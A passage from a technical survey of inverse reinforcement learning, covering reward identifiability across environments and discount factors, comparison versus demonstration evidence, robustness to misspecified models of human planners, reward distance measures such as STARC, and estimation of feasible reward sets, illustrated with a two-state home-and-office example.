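This gives V(B) − V(A) = 1. Substituting this back shows that both actions in A have the same reward and both actions in B have a reward 1 higher, which leaves only the constant unknown.

Cao and colleagues proved the general version, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, form a block of rows

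[ I − γ₁P₁ₐ,  −(I − γ₂P₂ₐ) ]

where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ are the transition matrices for that action in the two environments. Stack the blocks on top of one another. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. There are 2n unknown values, n for each environment, and the missing 1 is the constant.

The two experts can share an environment if they have different discount factors. In the two-state example, an agent with the true reward heads for the office 71% of the time with a discount factor of 0.9 and 62% of the time with a discount factor of 0.5. Under the log-policy reward, both agents would do so 71% of the time. Rolland and colleagues showed that two experts with different, known discount factors are enough if and only if a single expert would be enough to identify a state-only reward.

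In practice, the environments or discount factors have to differ enough to produce a measurable difference in behaviour. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the two agents' probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points, and an observer would need about 100,000 choices from each agent before this difference was as large as its standard error. With 0.9 and 0.5, fewer than 60 choices from each would be enough. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to small errors, and Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank test can be misleading when the transition probabilities are estimates.

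Some parts of a reward cannot be identified however many experts the observer watches. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent cannot affect. Adding 5 to the reward on every sunny day changes no decision in any environment, because the agent gets the same number of sunny days whatever it does. Rolland and colleagues proved that any such outside variable makes full identification impossible. Common examples in economics are stock prices and customer demand. The ambiguity matters only if the agent gains some influence over the variable, for example by becoming able to move to a sunnier city. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features can remove the ambiguity, if no such sum depends only on the weather.

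All these results also assume that the experts have the same reward. That is most plausible when one person faces a change that someone else imposed, and less so when two people happen to live in different cities. Rawat and Rust call it a luxury to be able to run experiments on the same subjects. Using differences in patience is also difficult because the observer rarely knows anyone's discount factor, though Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that recovers both the rewards and the discount factors from experts with different planning horizons.

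### Rewards that change over time

A person's reward may also change during the demonstrations. If it can change at every step, there is a separate unknown potential for each state and time, and even a deadline no longer helps the observer identify the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the possibilities by looking for the reward that changes the fewest times.

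The method works backwards from the last step. It finds the longest final stretch of behaviour that a single constant reward can explain, marks a change in the reward where this fails, and repeats from there. Because each stretch reaches as far back as possible, no other explanation has fewer changes, and the paper proves that the method finds this minimum in polynomial time. Several rewards may explain the same stretch, in which case the algorithm picks any one of them.

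The paper also considers rewards built from a small number of unknown features whose weights vary over time. Placing the rewards for each time step side by side gives a matrix whose rank is the number of features needed. Minimising the rank is hard, so the method minimises a convex substitute.

Preferring few changes or few features adds information if the person's goals are stable or simple, but the demonstrations provide only limited evidence that they are. For example, demonstrations can show that at least three goal changes are needed to explain the behaviour, but not that the person changed goals only three times.

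### Comparisons, demonstrations and what each leaves open

People can provide evidence about a reward by demonstrating behaviour or by watching two recordings of behaviour and saying which is better. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what each kind of evidence cannot determine about the reward, even with unlimited data. They allow the reward to depend on the next state as well as the present state and action.

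| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for transitions that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards for transitions the agent can't reach |
| Exact comparisons of gambles over whole paths | The same, and the scale of the reward |
| A soft-optimal policy | All potential shaping; how an action's average reward is divided among its possible next states |
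| An exactly optimal policy that shows every optimal action | The same, and how much worse the other actions are |
| Paths from an exactly optimal agent | The same, and nearly everything about states it doesn't visit |

In this table, "noisy" means that the person chooses between two recordings with softmax probabilities based on the recordings' total rewards. This noise helps the observer because the frequency of each choice shows how much the total rewards differ, while a person who always chooses the better recording reveals only the order of the rewards.

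Comparisons between short clips can distinguish rewards that demonstrations cannot. Suppose one clip shows the two-state agent spending a step at the office, and another shows it travelling there from home. Under the true reward, the clips are worth 1 and 0, and a person comparing them prefers the first 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward, they are worth 0 and 9, and the person almost always prefers the second. Comparing whole paths that start at home would not separate these rewards, because shaping adds the same amount to every such path.

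This benefit depends on how people judge clips. Someone might prefer the journey because it ends at the office, even if travelling is worth nothing. If people judge each clip by its reward plus the change in future prospects, their answers reveal only the soft advantage, which demonstrations already reveal. Skalse and colleagues also caution that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

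Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues call a source of evidence sufficient for a use if any two rewards that the source can't distinguish give the same result in that use. By this test, most of the sources in the table are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the original environment, but exact comparisons of clips may not be. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between the café and a bus that goes to the office or home with equal probability. Rewards of 0 at home, 1 at the office and 0.4 at the café rank the three places in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 0.6. The bus gives an average reward of 0.5 in both cases, so it is better than the café in the first and worse in the second.

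Transfer is much harder. In the original two-state example, "stay" never takes the agent from home to the office, so the reward for that transition could be −1,000 without affecting anything the observer sees. After the swap, the agent makes that transition whenever it chooses "stay" in A. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities change, the recovered reward can take any average value, even if the observer knew the optimal action values exactly. Anchors don't help, because they don't constrain the reward for transitions that never occurred. The two-environment calculation avoids the problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action, so "stay" must earn the same reward wherever it leads.

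Combining sources can help when each settles something the other leaves open. But Skalse and colleagues found that most sources leave similar things open within one environment, and they also suggest collecting data from several environments.

### Predictions that don't need the true reward

Some questions have the same answer under every reward that fits the behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues proved that an observer can compare the values of any two policies using the log-policy reward instead of the true one, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. This works because potential shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount. The table shows three policies in the two-state example, starting from A.

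| Policy | Total under the true reward | Total under the log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the office | 9.00 | −3.41 |
| The expert's own policy | 6.40 | −6.01 |
| Tosses a coin at every step | 4.50 | −7.91 |

The two columns differ by 12.41 in every row, so in both, always heading for the office earns 2.60 more than the expert's policy. These totals leave out any hidden reasons for the expert's choices, which could still make always heading for the office worse for the expert.

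Van der Laan and colleagues also show that the log-policy reward correctly predicts how a soft-optimal agent will act when some of its options are removed, for example when a platform withdraws a product. This is because the "if" half of the equivalence theorem holds for any set of actions, so rewards that differ by shaping still lead to the same choices when fewer actions are available.

This answers the question of the closed office, at least for a soft-optimal expert. With rewards of 0 at home, 1 at the office and 0.5 at the café, such an expert goes home 20% of the time, to the office 49% and to the café 31%. If the office closes and nothing else changes, every reward that fits these choices implies that the expert will go to the café 61% of the time and home 39%. An exactly optimal expert would never have visited the café, so the observer could not have predicted where it would go once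 the office closed.

Rawat and Rust cite similar findings by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who showed that some important classes of economic forecast do not depend on which of the fitting rewards an analyst chooses. Forecasts for new transition probabilities generally do depend on that choice. The observer can predict what the expert will do when the office closes, but needs further assumptions to predict what it will do when the road to the office starts leading to the café.

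## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong, 2016 to 2026

Cao and colleagues' equivalence theorem, like most of the results that build on it, assumes that the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. The usual behavioural models treat people as optimal or nearly so, but people misjudge, procrastinate and give in to temptation. Skalse (2025) argues in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that behavioural models of people will always contain some error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

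*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts writing it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, as people often do. An observer who instead thinks the student overvalues short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A program acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

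### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as a rule that turns a reward into a policy. A planner p and a reward r explain a policy π if p(r) = π. For any policy π and any reward, some planner satisfies this, because a planner can return π whatever the reward is. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward.

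The table gives four explanations for why the two-state expert moves at home (A) and stays at the office (B). The last column shows what an assistant would do if it maximised the inferred reward on the expert's behalf.

| Planner | Reward | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 0 at home, 1 at the office | Goes to the office and stays |
| Minimises total reward | 0 at home, −1 at the office | Stays at home |
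| Maximises the immediate reward only | 1 for each of the expert's actions, 0 for the others | Repeats the expert's actions, whatever their effects |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |

Watching the expert in several environments can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it does not distinguish the top two rows, because an agent that minimises −r makes the same choices as one that maximises r under any transition probabilities.

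The assistant also has no policy that is safe under both r and −r. A policy's regret is the value it loses relative to the best policy for the true reward. For any policy, the regrets under r and −r add up to the gap in value under r between the best and worst policies, so at least one regret must be half the gap or more. In the two-state example, an assistant that starts at home and tosses a coin at every step loses 4.5 whether the expert likes or dislikes the office. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues.

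### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the evidence, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that writes out its planner and reward. They argued as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and this takes only a short instruction. The policy therefore needs a program hardly longer than the one for the simplest explanation.
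2. Given a program for the policy, a few extra lines produce a planner that ignores the reward, or a reward of 1 for each of the policy's actions.
3. These useless explanations are therefore almost as short as the simplest one.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code. For every sensible explanation, there is one of nearly the same length with the opposite reward.

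The argument needs a programming language in which these operations are short. Ordinary languages qualify, although someone could design one in which the right explanation is a single symbol. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the right explanation of a person is much longer than the useless ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for something, and why this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The evidence for the conjecture is qualitative, and the conjecture may not hold for simpler agents. If the two-state expert plans perfectly, the right explanation is about as short as any other. Step 4 doesn't depend on the conjecture, so even then simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer an expert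 who likes the office over one who hates it.

People often agree when they infer what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what others want and how well they plan, which the paper calls normative assumptions. In its example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think his confidence means he has them. These two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show which reward she had, but only if a variable named "probability of winning" really represented that probability.

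### Known biases and learned biases

One response is to build a known bias into the behavioural model. Most people offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days choose the $110, but 30 days later some of them would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. A fixed discount factor cannot produce this reversal, because it gives a day's delay the same weight whenever the delay comes. Hyperbolic discounting can produce it, for example by dividing the value of money by 1 + 0.2d when the money is d days away. Thirty days ahead, the two amounts are worth $14.29 and $15.28, but on the day itself they are worth $100 and $91.67.

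Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with biases of this kind, in work from 2015 and 2016 that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Two people with the same bias can still behave differently. In a grid world that Shah and colleagues use as an illustration, a "naive" hyperbolic discounter heads for a large reward but gives in to a smaller one on the way. A "sophisticated" one foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. An observer who assumed near-optimal planning could wrongly conclude that the naive discounter prefers the smaller reward and that the sophisticated one dislikes it.

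Modelling a demonstrator's bias incorrectly can harm reward inference more than the bias itself does. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases in random MDPs and a driving task. With the correct model of a bias, the bias sometimes hindered inference and sometimes helped. Wrongly assuming near-optimal choices reduced accuracy by much more than any of the differences between biases. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and took a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. Under the near-optimal assumption, this choice implied that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one.

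Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They used a neural network with a built-in approximation of value iteration, which takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, and that the observer already knows the person's reward on some of them. The method has two steps:

1. On the tasks with known rewards, train the network to reproduce the person's policies.
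2. On the other tasks, keep the network fixed and adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the person's.

When the observer knows the rewards, it can rule out a planner that minimises reward, because it sees people trying to get what they want. In another version without known rewards, Shah and colleagues assumed that the person is close to optimal and pushed the network towards optimal planning.

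"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn how a person plans from demonstrations, using simulated people who were naive, sophisticated, overconfident, underconfident or short-sighted. Learning the planner helped somewhat compared with assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccurate planning did much more harm. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better, even when the network had access to known rewards. This result may depend on the quality of neural planners in 2019, but with or without known rewards, the method also needed assumptions about people that the demonstrations could not supply.

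### Which errors are harmless

Since some error is unavoidable, it matters how much error IRL can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. Let f be the model the observer assumes, g the model the demonstrator follows, and r* the true reward. With unlimited data, the observer sees the policy g(r*) and returns some reward r̂ with f(r̂) = g(r*). For f to count as robust to the error, r̂ must always be equivalent to r*. In addition, f must (1) yield a reward equivalent to the true one when f is correct and (2) be able to produce every policy that g produces.

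They consider two kinds of equivalence between rewards: having the same optimal policies, and the stronger condition of ranking all policies in the same order. They prove that the stronger condition holds exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes in how an action's average reward is divided among its possible next states.

| Observer's assumption | What the demonstrator actually does | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
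|---|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Amir's model | Follows the model at a different temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Ramachandran and Amir's model | Takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | Yes | Only if the temperature is the sole error |
| Soft optimality | Is soft-optimal at a different temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Soft optimality | Anything else | Sometimes | No |
| Exact optimality | Anything else | No | No |
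| Any of these models | Has a different discount factor or faces different transition probabilities | No | No |

Here "no" means only that a correct answer is not guaranteed. A wrong temperature is harmless because it only multiplies every recovered reward by the same number.

The second row covers many kinds of mistake. For example, someone who is tired in the mornings might pick the best action 80% of the time at home and 95% of the time at the office. An observer using Ramachandran and Amir's model would still infer the right optimal policies, but might misjudge how much worse the alternatives are. Soft optimality is less robust because a soft-optimal agent also values having many options later, so its most likely action may not be the best one.

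These guarantees apply only to the original environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), who found that a mistake about which options the person had can be catastrophic.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

A test of equivalence cannot distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a completely wrong one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how far the recovered reward is from the true one. Euclidean distance is misleading because it does not reflect how rewards rank policies. Rewards of 0 at home and 1 at the office are far from rewards of 0 and 1,000, although both rank all policies in the same order. Rewards of 0 and 0.001 are close to rewards of 0.001 and 0, but rank policies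 in opposite orders.

Their measure, STARC, removes the differences that don't affect the ranking:

1. Replace each reward with the one that has the smallest sum of squares among all those that differ from it only by shaping or by how an action's reward is divided among next states.
2. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

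The distance is 0 if the rewards rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In the two-state example, all state rewards that favour the office are at distance 0 from one another and at distance 1 from those that favour home. A reward that is indifferent between all policies is at distance 0.5 from every other reward. By Skalse and Abate's formula, the angle between two rewards at distance 0.5 is 60 degrees, and perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart, although Skalse and Abate describe two rewards at distance 0.5 as nearly perpendicular.

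The worst-case loss of value from optimising the wrong reward lies between two fixed multiples of the STARC distance between that reward and the true one. An earlier measure, EPIC, has no such guarantee. It depends on how an action's reward is divided among next states, so two rewards that no observer could distinguish by watching behaviour can have an EPIC distance of almost 1.

Skalse and Abate used this distance to describe exactly which errors are tolerable for Ramachandran and Amir's model and for soft optimality. The recovered reward is always within ε of the true one if and only if the demonstrator acts as the assumed model would for some reward within ε of the true one.

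A small change in behaviour can be enough to fail this test. A soft-optimal agent with a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 heads for the office 50.2% of the time if the office is worth 0.01 more than home, and 49.8% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. An error of less than half a percentage point can therefore reverse the recovered ranking. Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because rewards of 100 at home and 100.01 at the office lead to the same choices as 0 and 0.01. Skalse and Abate proved that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 under such small errors. An agent that barely cares where it is loses little from the mistake, but an agent with strong preferences and a very high temperature behaves the same way and could lose a lot.

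### A wrong discount factor

Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. In the two-state example, if the reward depends only on the state, assuming the wrong discount factor changes the size of the inferred reward difference but not how the reward ranks policies. A soft-optimal agent's log odds of heading for the office are then γ(r(B) − r(A)). The expert's log odds are 0.9, so an observer who correctly assumes γ = 0.9 infers a difference of 1, while one who assumes γ = 0.5 infers a difference of 1.8.

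With more places, the same error can lead to wrong choices. Suppose someone at home is indifferent between a café one step away and an office five steps away, and will stay wherever they go. The office is worth 1 per step, and home and the road are worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the café must be worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 per step. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 infers 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. A new bus takes one step and is equally likely to reach the office or return home. The bus is worth 0.5 on average, so the person still prefers the café, but the observer predicts that they will take the bus.

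If the reward can also depend on the action, even a tiny error in γ can reverse the ranking. An observer who assumes γ = 0.89 can explain the soft-optimal expert perfectly with these rewards:

| State and action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Home, stay | 20.8 |
| Home, move | 199.7 |
| Office, stay | −0.3 |
| Office, move | −179.2 |

These rewards are almost entirely shaping, with a potential of magnitude 200 at home. At γ = 0.89 the shaping cancels out, but at the true value of 0.9 it leaves an extra 0.01 × 200 = 2 for each arrival at home. The expert's real preference adds only 0.9 for each arrival at the office. Staying at home forever therefore earns 208, while moving to the office and staying there earns 197. The STARC distance from the true reward is 1, the maximum. A learner that also plans with γ = 0.89 would still head for the office, so nobody would notice the problem until someone corrected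 the discount factor.

Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of failure is general. Whenever actions affect the next state, an observer whose discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. In their example, a person walks on a slippery floor, where trying to go right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If the rewards for moving left are the negatives of these, and moving straight up or down earns 0, the two schemes produce identical behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes as intended, the first scheme rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

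Both proofs allow any reward. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards may exclude the troublesome pairs, as allowing only state rewards does in the two-state example. Preferring small rewards can also help. In the same example, the action-dependent reward with the smallest sum of squares ranks policies correctly even at an assumed γ of 0.5. This works because the example is symmetric, so it is not guaranteed in general.

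### Worst cases and typical errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about typical errors, though they too found bad worst cases. They measured the squared error in the reward's parameters θ. They showed that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but produces more than half the largest possible error. They constructed this demonstrator by making exactly the recorded actions more likely and leaving everything else almost unchanged, which is a bias real people are unlikely to have.

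Hong and colleagues then found a condition that limits the error. With unlimited data, the argument is short. Let L(θ) be the average of −log(probability) that the assumed model gives to the demonstrator's actions. The observer picks the θ̂ that minimises L. Suppose L curves upwards everywhere by at least c > 0. Then the true parameter θ* satisfies

(c/2)‖θ* − θ̂‖² ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ̂)

L(θ) equals the entropy of the demonstrator's choices plus D(θ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those choices and the model's predictions. The entropy cancels, and D is never negative, so

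‖θ* − θ̂‖² ≤ (2/c) D(θ*) ∎

In the two-state example, let θ be the difference between the office and home, and suppose again that the observer assumes γ = 0.5 when the true value is 0.9. The divergence at θ* = 1 is 0.017, and the curvature between 1 and 1.8 is at least 0.051. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 0.82, and the actual error is 0.8. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence in terms of the error in γ, but that bound is much looser and gives 32 in this example.

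The curvature condition can fail. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in which going up in a small grid is the best choice when θ is low or high, but not in between. They also assume that exactly one reward fits best, which excludes shaped rewards like the one in the table above. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and that a small error in the parameters can still reverse the ranking of policies. Their own criterion is strict, since a single bad reward counts against a model however implausible that reward is. They suggest a probabilistic version as future work.

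Hong and colleagues tested their prediction on grid worlds and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The simulated demonstrators were short-sighted, misunderstood how their actions worked, or were still learning the task. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with the divergence.

Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then inferred the reward using behavioural models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The closer the model was to the human policy, the more accurate the inferred reward was, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the reward. But the only unknown part of the reward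 was a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad, so the inference could not produce the shaped rewards that cause the worst failures.

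## Estimating the set of compatible rewards, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues proposed estimating the whole feasible reward set and leaving the choice of reward to whoever uses it, instead of adding another rule for picking one. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli worked out how much data estimating the set takes.

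### The distance between two sets

They consider tasks with T steps and rewards between −1 and 1, which may change from step to step. A reward makes the expert's policy optimal if and only if it has the form

rₜ(s, a) = Vₜ(s) − Σₛ′ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) − gₜ(s, a)

This is the earlier formula for the feasible set, but with a finite horizon instead of discounting, so V is zero after the last step. The gaps g are again zero for the expert's actions and nonnegative for the others.

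An observer who has only estimates of P and the policy can only estimate the set of compatible rewards. Metelli and colleagues compare the estimated set with the true one using the Hausdorff distance. Each reward in either set has a nearest reward in the other, where the distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any entry. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these nearest distances. If it is 0.1, every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most 0.1 in every entry.

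Suppose the observer knows which actions the expert takes but has an estimate P̂ of the transitions. Let ρ be the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of

(T − t + 1) × Σₛ′ |Pₜ(s′ | s, a) − P̂ₜ(s′ | s, a)|

The distance between the true and estimated sets is then at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). To see why, take any reward in the true set, keep its V and g, and replace P with P̂. Values at step t are at most T − t + 1 in size, so no entry changes by more than ρ. The new reward fits the estimated problem, but its entries may be as large as 1 + ρ. Dividing by 1 + ρ brings them back into range and leaves a total change of at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). The same argument works in the other direction. ∎

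In a 20-step task, a total error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities gives ρ = 0.2 and a distance of at most 0.33. If the observer also has to estimate the policy, mistakes about which actions the expert ever takes add to ρ. How often the expert takes each action doesn't matter, because an exactly optimal expert takes an action only if no other is better.

This guarantee can fail when the observer restricts the rewards. Suppose an expert can take a red bus, which goes to the office 50.1% of the time and home otherwise, or a blue bus, which goes to either with equal probability. The expert takes the red bus. If rewards depend only on the state, the office must be worth at least as much as home. An observer who estimates 49.9% for the red bus concludes the opposite, and the estimated set of compatible rewards is at distance 1 from the true set, however small the error. If rewards may also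 depend on the action, a tiny bonus for boarding the red bus explains the choice, and the estimated set stays close to the true one. State-only rewards often transfer better, but the restriction makes their feasible set harder to estimate. Metelli and colleagues found similar jumps for rewards that must stay the same at every step, and for rewards that must favour the expert's action by a fixed margin.

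### How much data the set requires

Suppose the observer can try any action in any state at any step, and wants a distance of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With n states and k actions, the number of samples required in the worst case is of the order of

(T³nk / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + n)

Metelli and colleagues proved that no method can do better, and that sampling every combination equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

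There are Tnk combinations of step, state and action to sample. Another factor of T² appears because an error in one transition affects the value of all the steps after it. Halving ε takes four times as many samples, but reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% only doubles log(1/δ). The extra n comes from estimating the whole set. For one given reward, the observer needs only the average value of the next state, but the set contains rewards with every possible pattern of values, so the observer must know the whole distribution over next states. The 2021 guarantee lacked this factor because it compared the sets only through a chosen pair of rewards.

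If the transitions are the same at every step, T² replaces T³. Even so, with five actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the lower bound is about 870,000 samples for 100 states and 3.3 million for 200.

Reinforcement learning handles large state spaces by using features, so that experience in one state helps in others. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, proved that features are not enough to make the feasible set learnable. Suppose a commuter can walk or take the tram from each of a million addresses. Walking is worth 0, and the tram is worth the same unknown amount θ everywhere. If the commuter always takes the tram, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the commuter walks from just one address and takes the tram from the rest, only θ = 0 fits, so the observer has to check every address.

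They suggest scoring each reward by how much less value the expert gets under it than the best policy would. Members of the feasible set score 0. Under θ = 1, the commuter loses a millionth on average by walking from one address in a million, so the score hardly changes. Their algorithm explores the environment without a reward, then accepts or rejects any candidate reward by comparing its estimated score with a threshold. In environments described by d features, the exploration needed grows with d², not with the number of states. The score measures only fit, so a reward of zero everywhere also scores 0.

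### Actions missing from the recordings

Often the observer has only existing recordings and can't test actions in the environment. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) therefore count a reward as compatible if the expert's policy earns the highest possible total from the starting states, even if the policy is not optimal in states it never reaches. Rewards in those states can take almost any value, as long as the expert could not have earned a higher total by going there.

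Checking whether other actions would have earned more reward requires knowing where they lead, which the demonstrations don't show. Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets. The inner set contains the rewards that fit under every transition law consistent with the demonstrations, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one. The true set lies between them, and Lazzati and colleagues proved that the same data can't give tighter bounds.

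In the two-state example, suppose the expert starts at home, moves to the office and stays there. The recordings never show "stay" at home or "move" at the office.

| Candidate reward | Fits in the true environment | In the inner set | In the outer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at home, 1 at the office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, plus 0.5 for choosing "stay" at home | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 at home, 0 at the office | No | No | Yes |

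With the bonus of 0.5, staying at home for one step is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, less than the 9 from moving at once. But if "stay" led to the office, it would be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, and the expert would have made a mistake. The last reward fits if both unrecorded actions lead to the office, because the expert then had no way to remain at home. These recordings therefore can't rule out that the expert prefers home.

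With recordings of a deterministic expert alone, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. This makes IRL much like cloning, a general result that Lazzati and colleagues call "a bitter lesson". Recordings of other people, even non-experts, can help. Once someone has shown that "stay" keeps the agent at home, the reward with the bonus joins the inner set and the reward that favours home leaves the outer set.

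Their algorithm PIRLO also allows for estimation error, by shrinking the inner set and enlarging the outer one until the true set lies between them with high probability. A user can then classify a reward from any other IRL method as compatible, incompatible, or undecided by the data. The number of expert recordings needed depends on how often the rarest state appears, not on ε, because a single visit reveals what a deterministic expert does in a state. If a state appears in 1% of recordings, about 460 recordings give a 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

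### Acting without knowing which reward is right

A user doesn't need to choose a reward if one plan is best under every reward in the set. In the café example, going straight to the office is optimal under every feasible state reward, even if the actions later swap effects. If the expert is soft-optimal, the user can also compare policies in an unchanged environment without choosing a reward or estimating the set. Van der Laan and colleagues derive confidence intervals for these comparisons. The intervals remain valid in large samples when flexible machine-learning models estimate the expert's policy and the transitions.

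If the office closes, some feasible rewards favour home and others the café. A cautious user can minimise the largest possible regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best plan. Suppose home and the café are each worth between 0 and 1 per step. Starting from home, either staying for good or going to the café for good could lose 9. Tossing a coin to choose between these plans loses at most 4.5 on average. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, object that such worst-case planning can be too conservative, is generally hard to compute, and depends on the limits placed on the rewards.

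They average over the set instead. As in Bayesian IRL, the policy with the lowest average regret is the optimal policy for the average reward. Choosing how to weight the rewards is difficult, because even giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. The table shows how often each policy is optimal in the two-state example when each action in each state has its own reward.

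| Policy | Share of rewards that make it optimal |
|---|---|
| Head for the office | 34% |
| Head for home | 34% |
| Move in both states | 29% |
| Stay in both states | 3% |

An observer who used these weights would assume, before seeing any data, that experts who stay put are about a tenth as common as experts who move back and forth.

Lazzati and Metelli limit the values V and the gaps g instead of the rewards, and choose the limits so that every policy gets the same weight. V is then as likely to be positive as negative, so its terms cancel in the average reward, or centroid, and only the average gap remains. For an exactly optimal expert, the rescaled centroid is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in every state the expert visits. For a soft-optimal expert who can reach every state, the same cancellation leaves log π(a | s), the log-policy reward.

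The formula contains no transition probabilities, so the centroid is easy to estimate from demonstrations alone but contains no information about where the expert wanted to go. After the swap in the two-state example, an agent that plans with the centroid therefore repeats the expert's old actions.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. On a 10 × 10 grid, they reversed the effects of all four direction actions and, in some tests, made certain squares off limits. Agents that planned with the centroid tried to repeat the expert's actions in the squares where the expert had taken them. Unlike a plain clone, such an agent can plan a route back to those squares. Repeating the actions makes sense if the expert valued the actions themselves, but not if it valued the squares they led to.

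### Several demonstrators, none of them optimal

More data can narrow the set of compatible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) used weaker demonstrators alongside an optimal one to do this. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require an optimal demonstrator. They assume that someone can state an upper limit on how much value each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. Their set contains every reward consistent with all these limits, so adding a demonstrator may shrink the set but cannot enlarge it.

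For example, suppose there are three errands, each of which can be done right or wrong. Doing them right instead of wrong is worth x₁, x₂ and x₃, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1. The true values are 1/3 each. Three demonstrators each get a different errand wrong and the other two right, so each loses 1/3.

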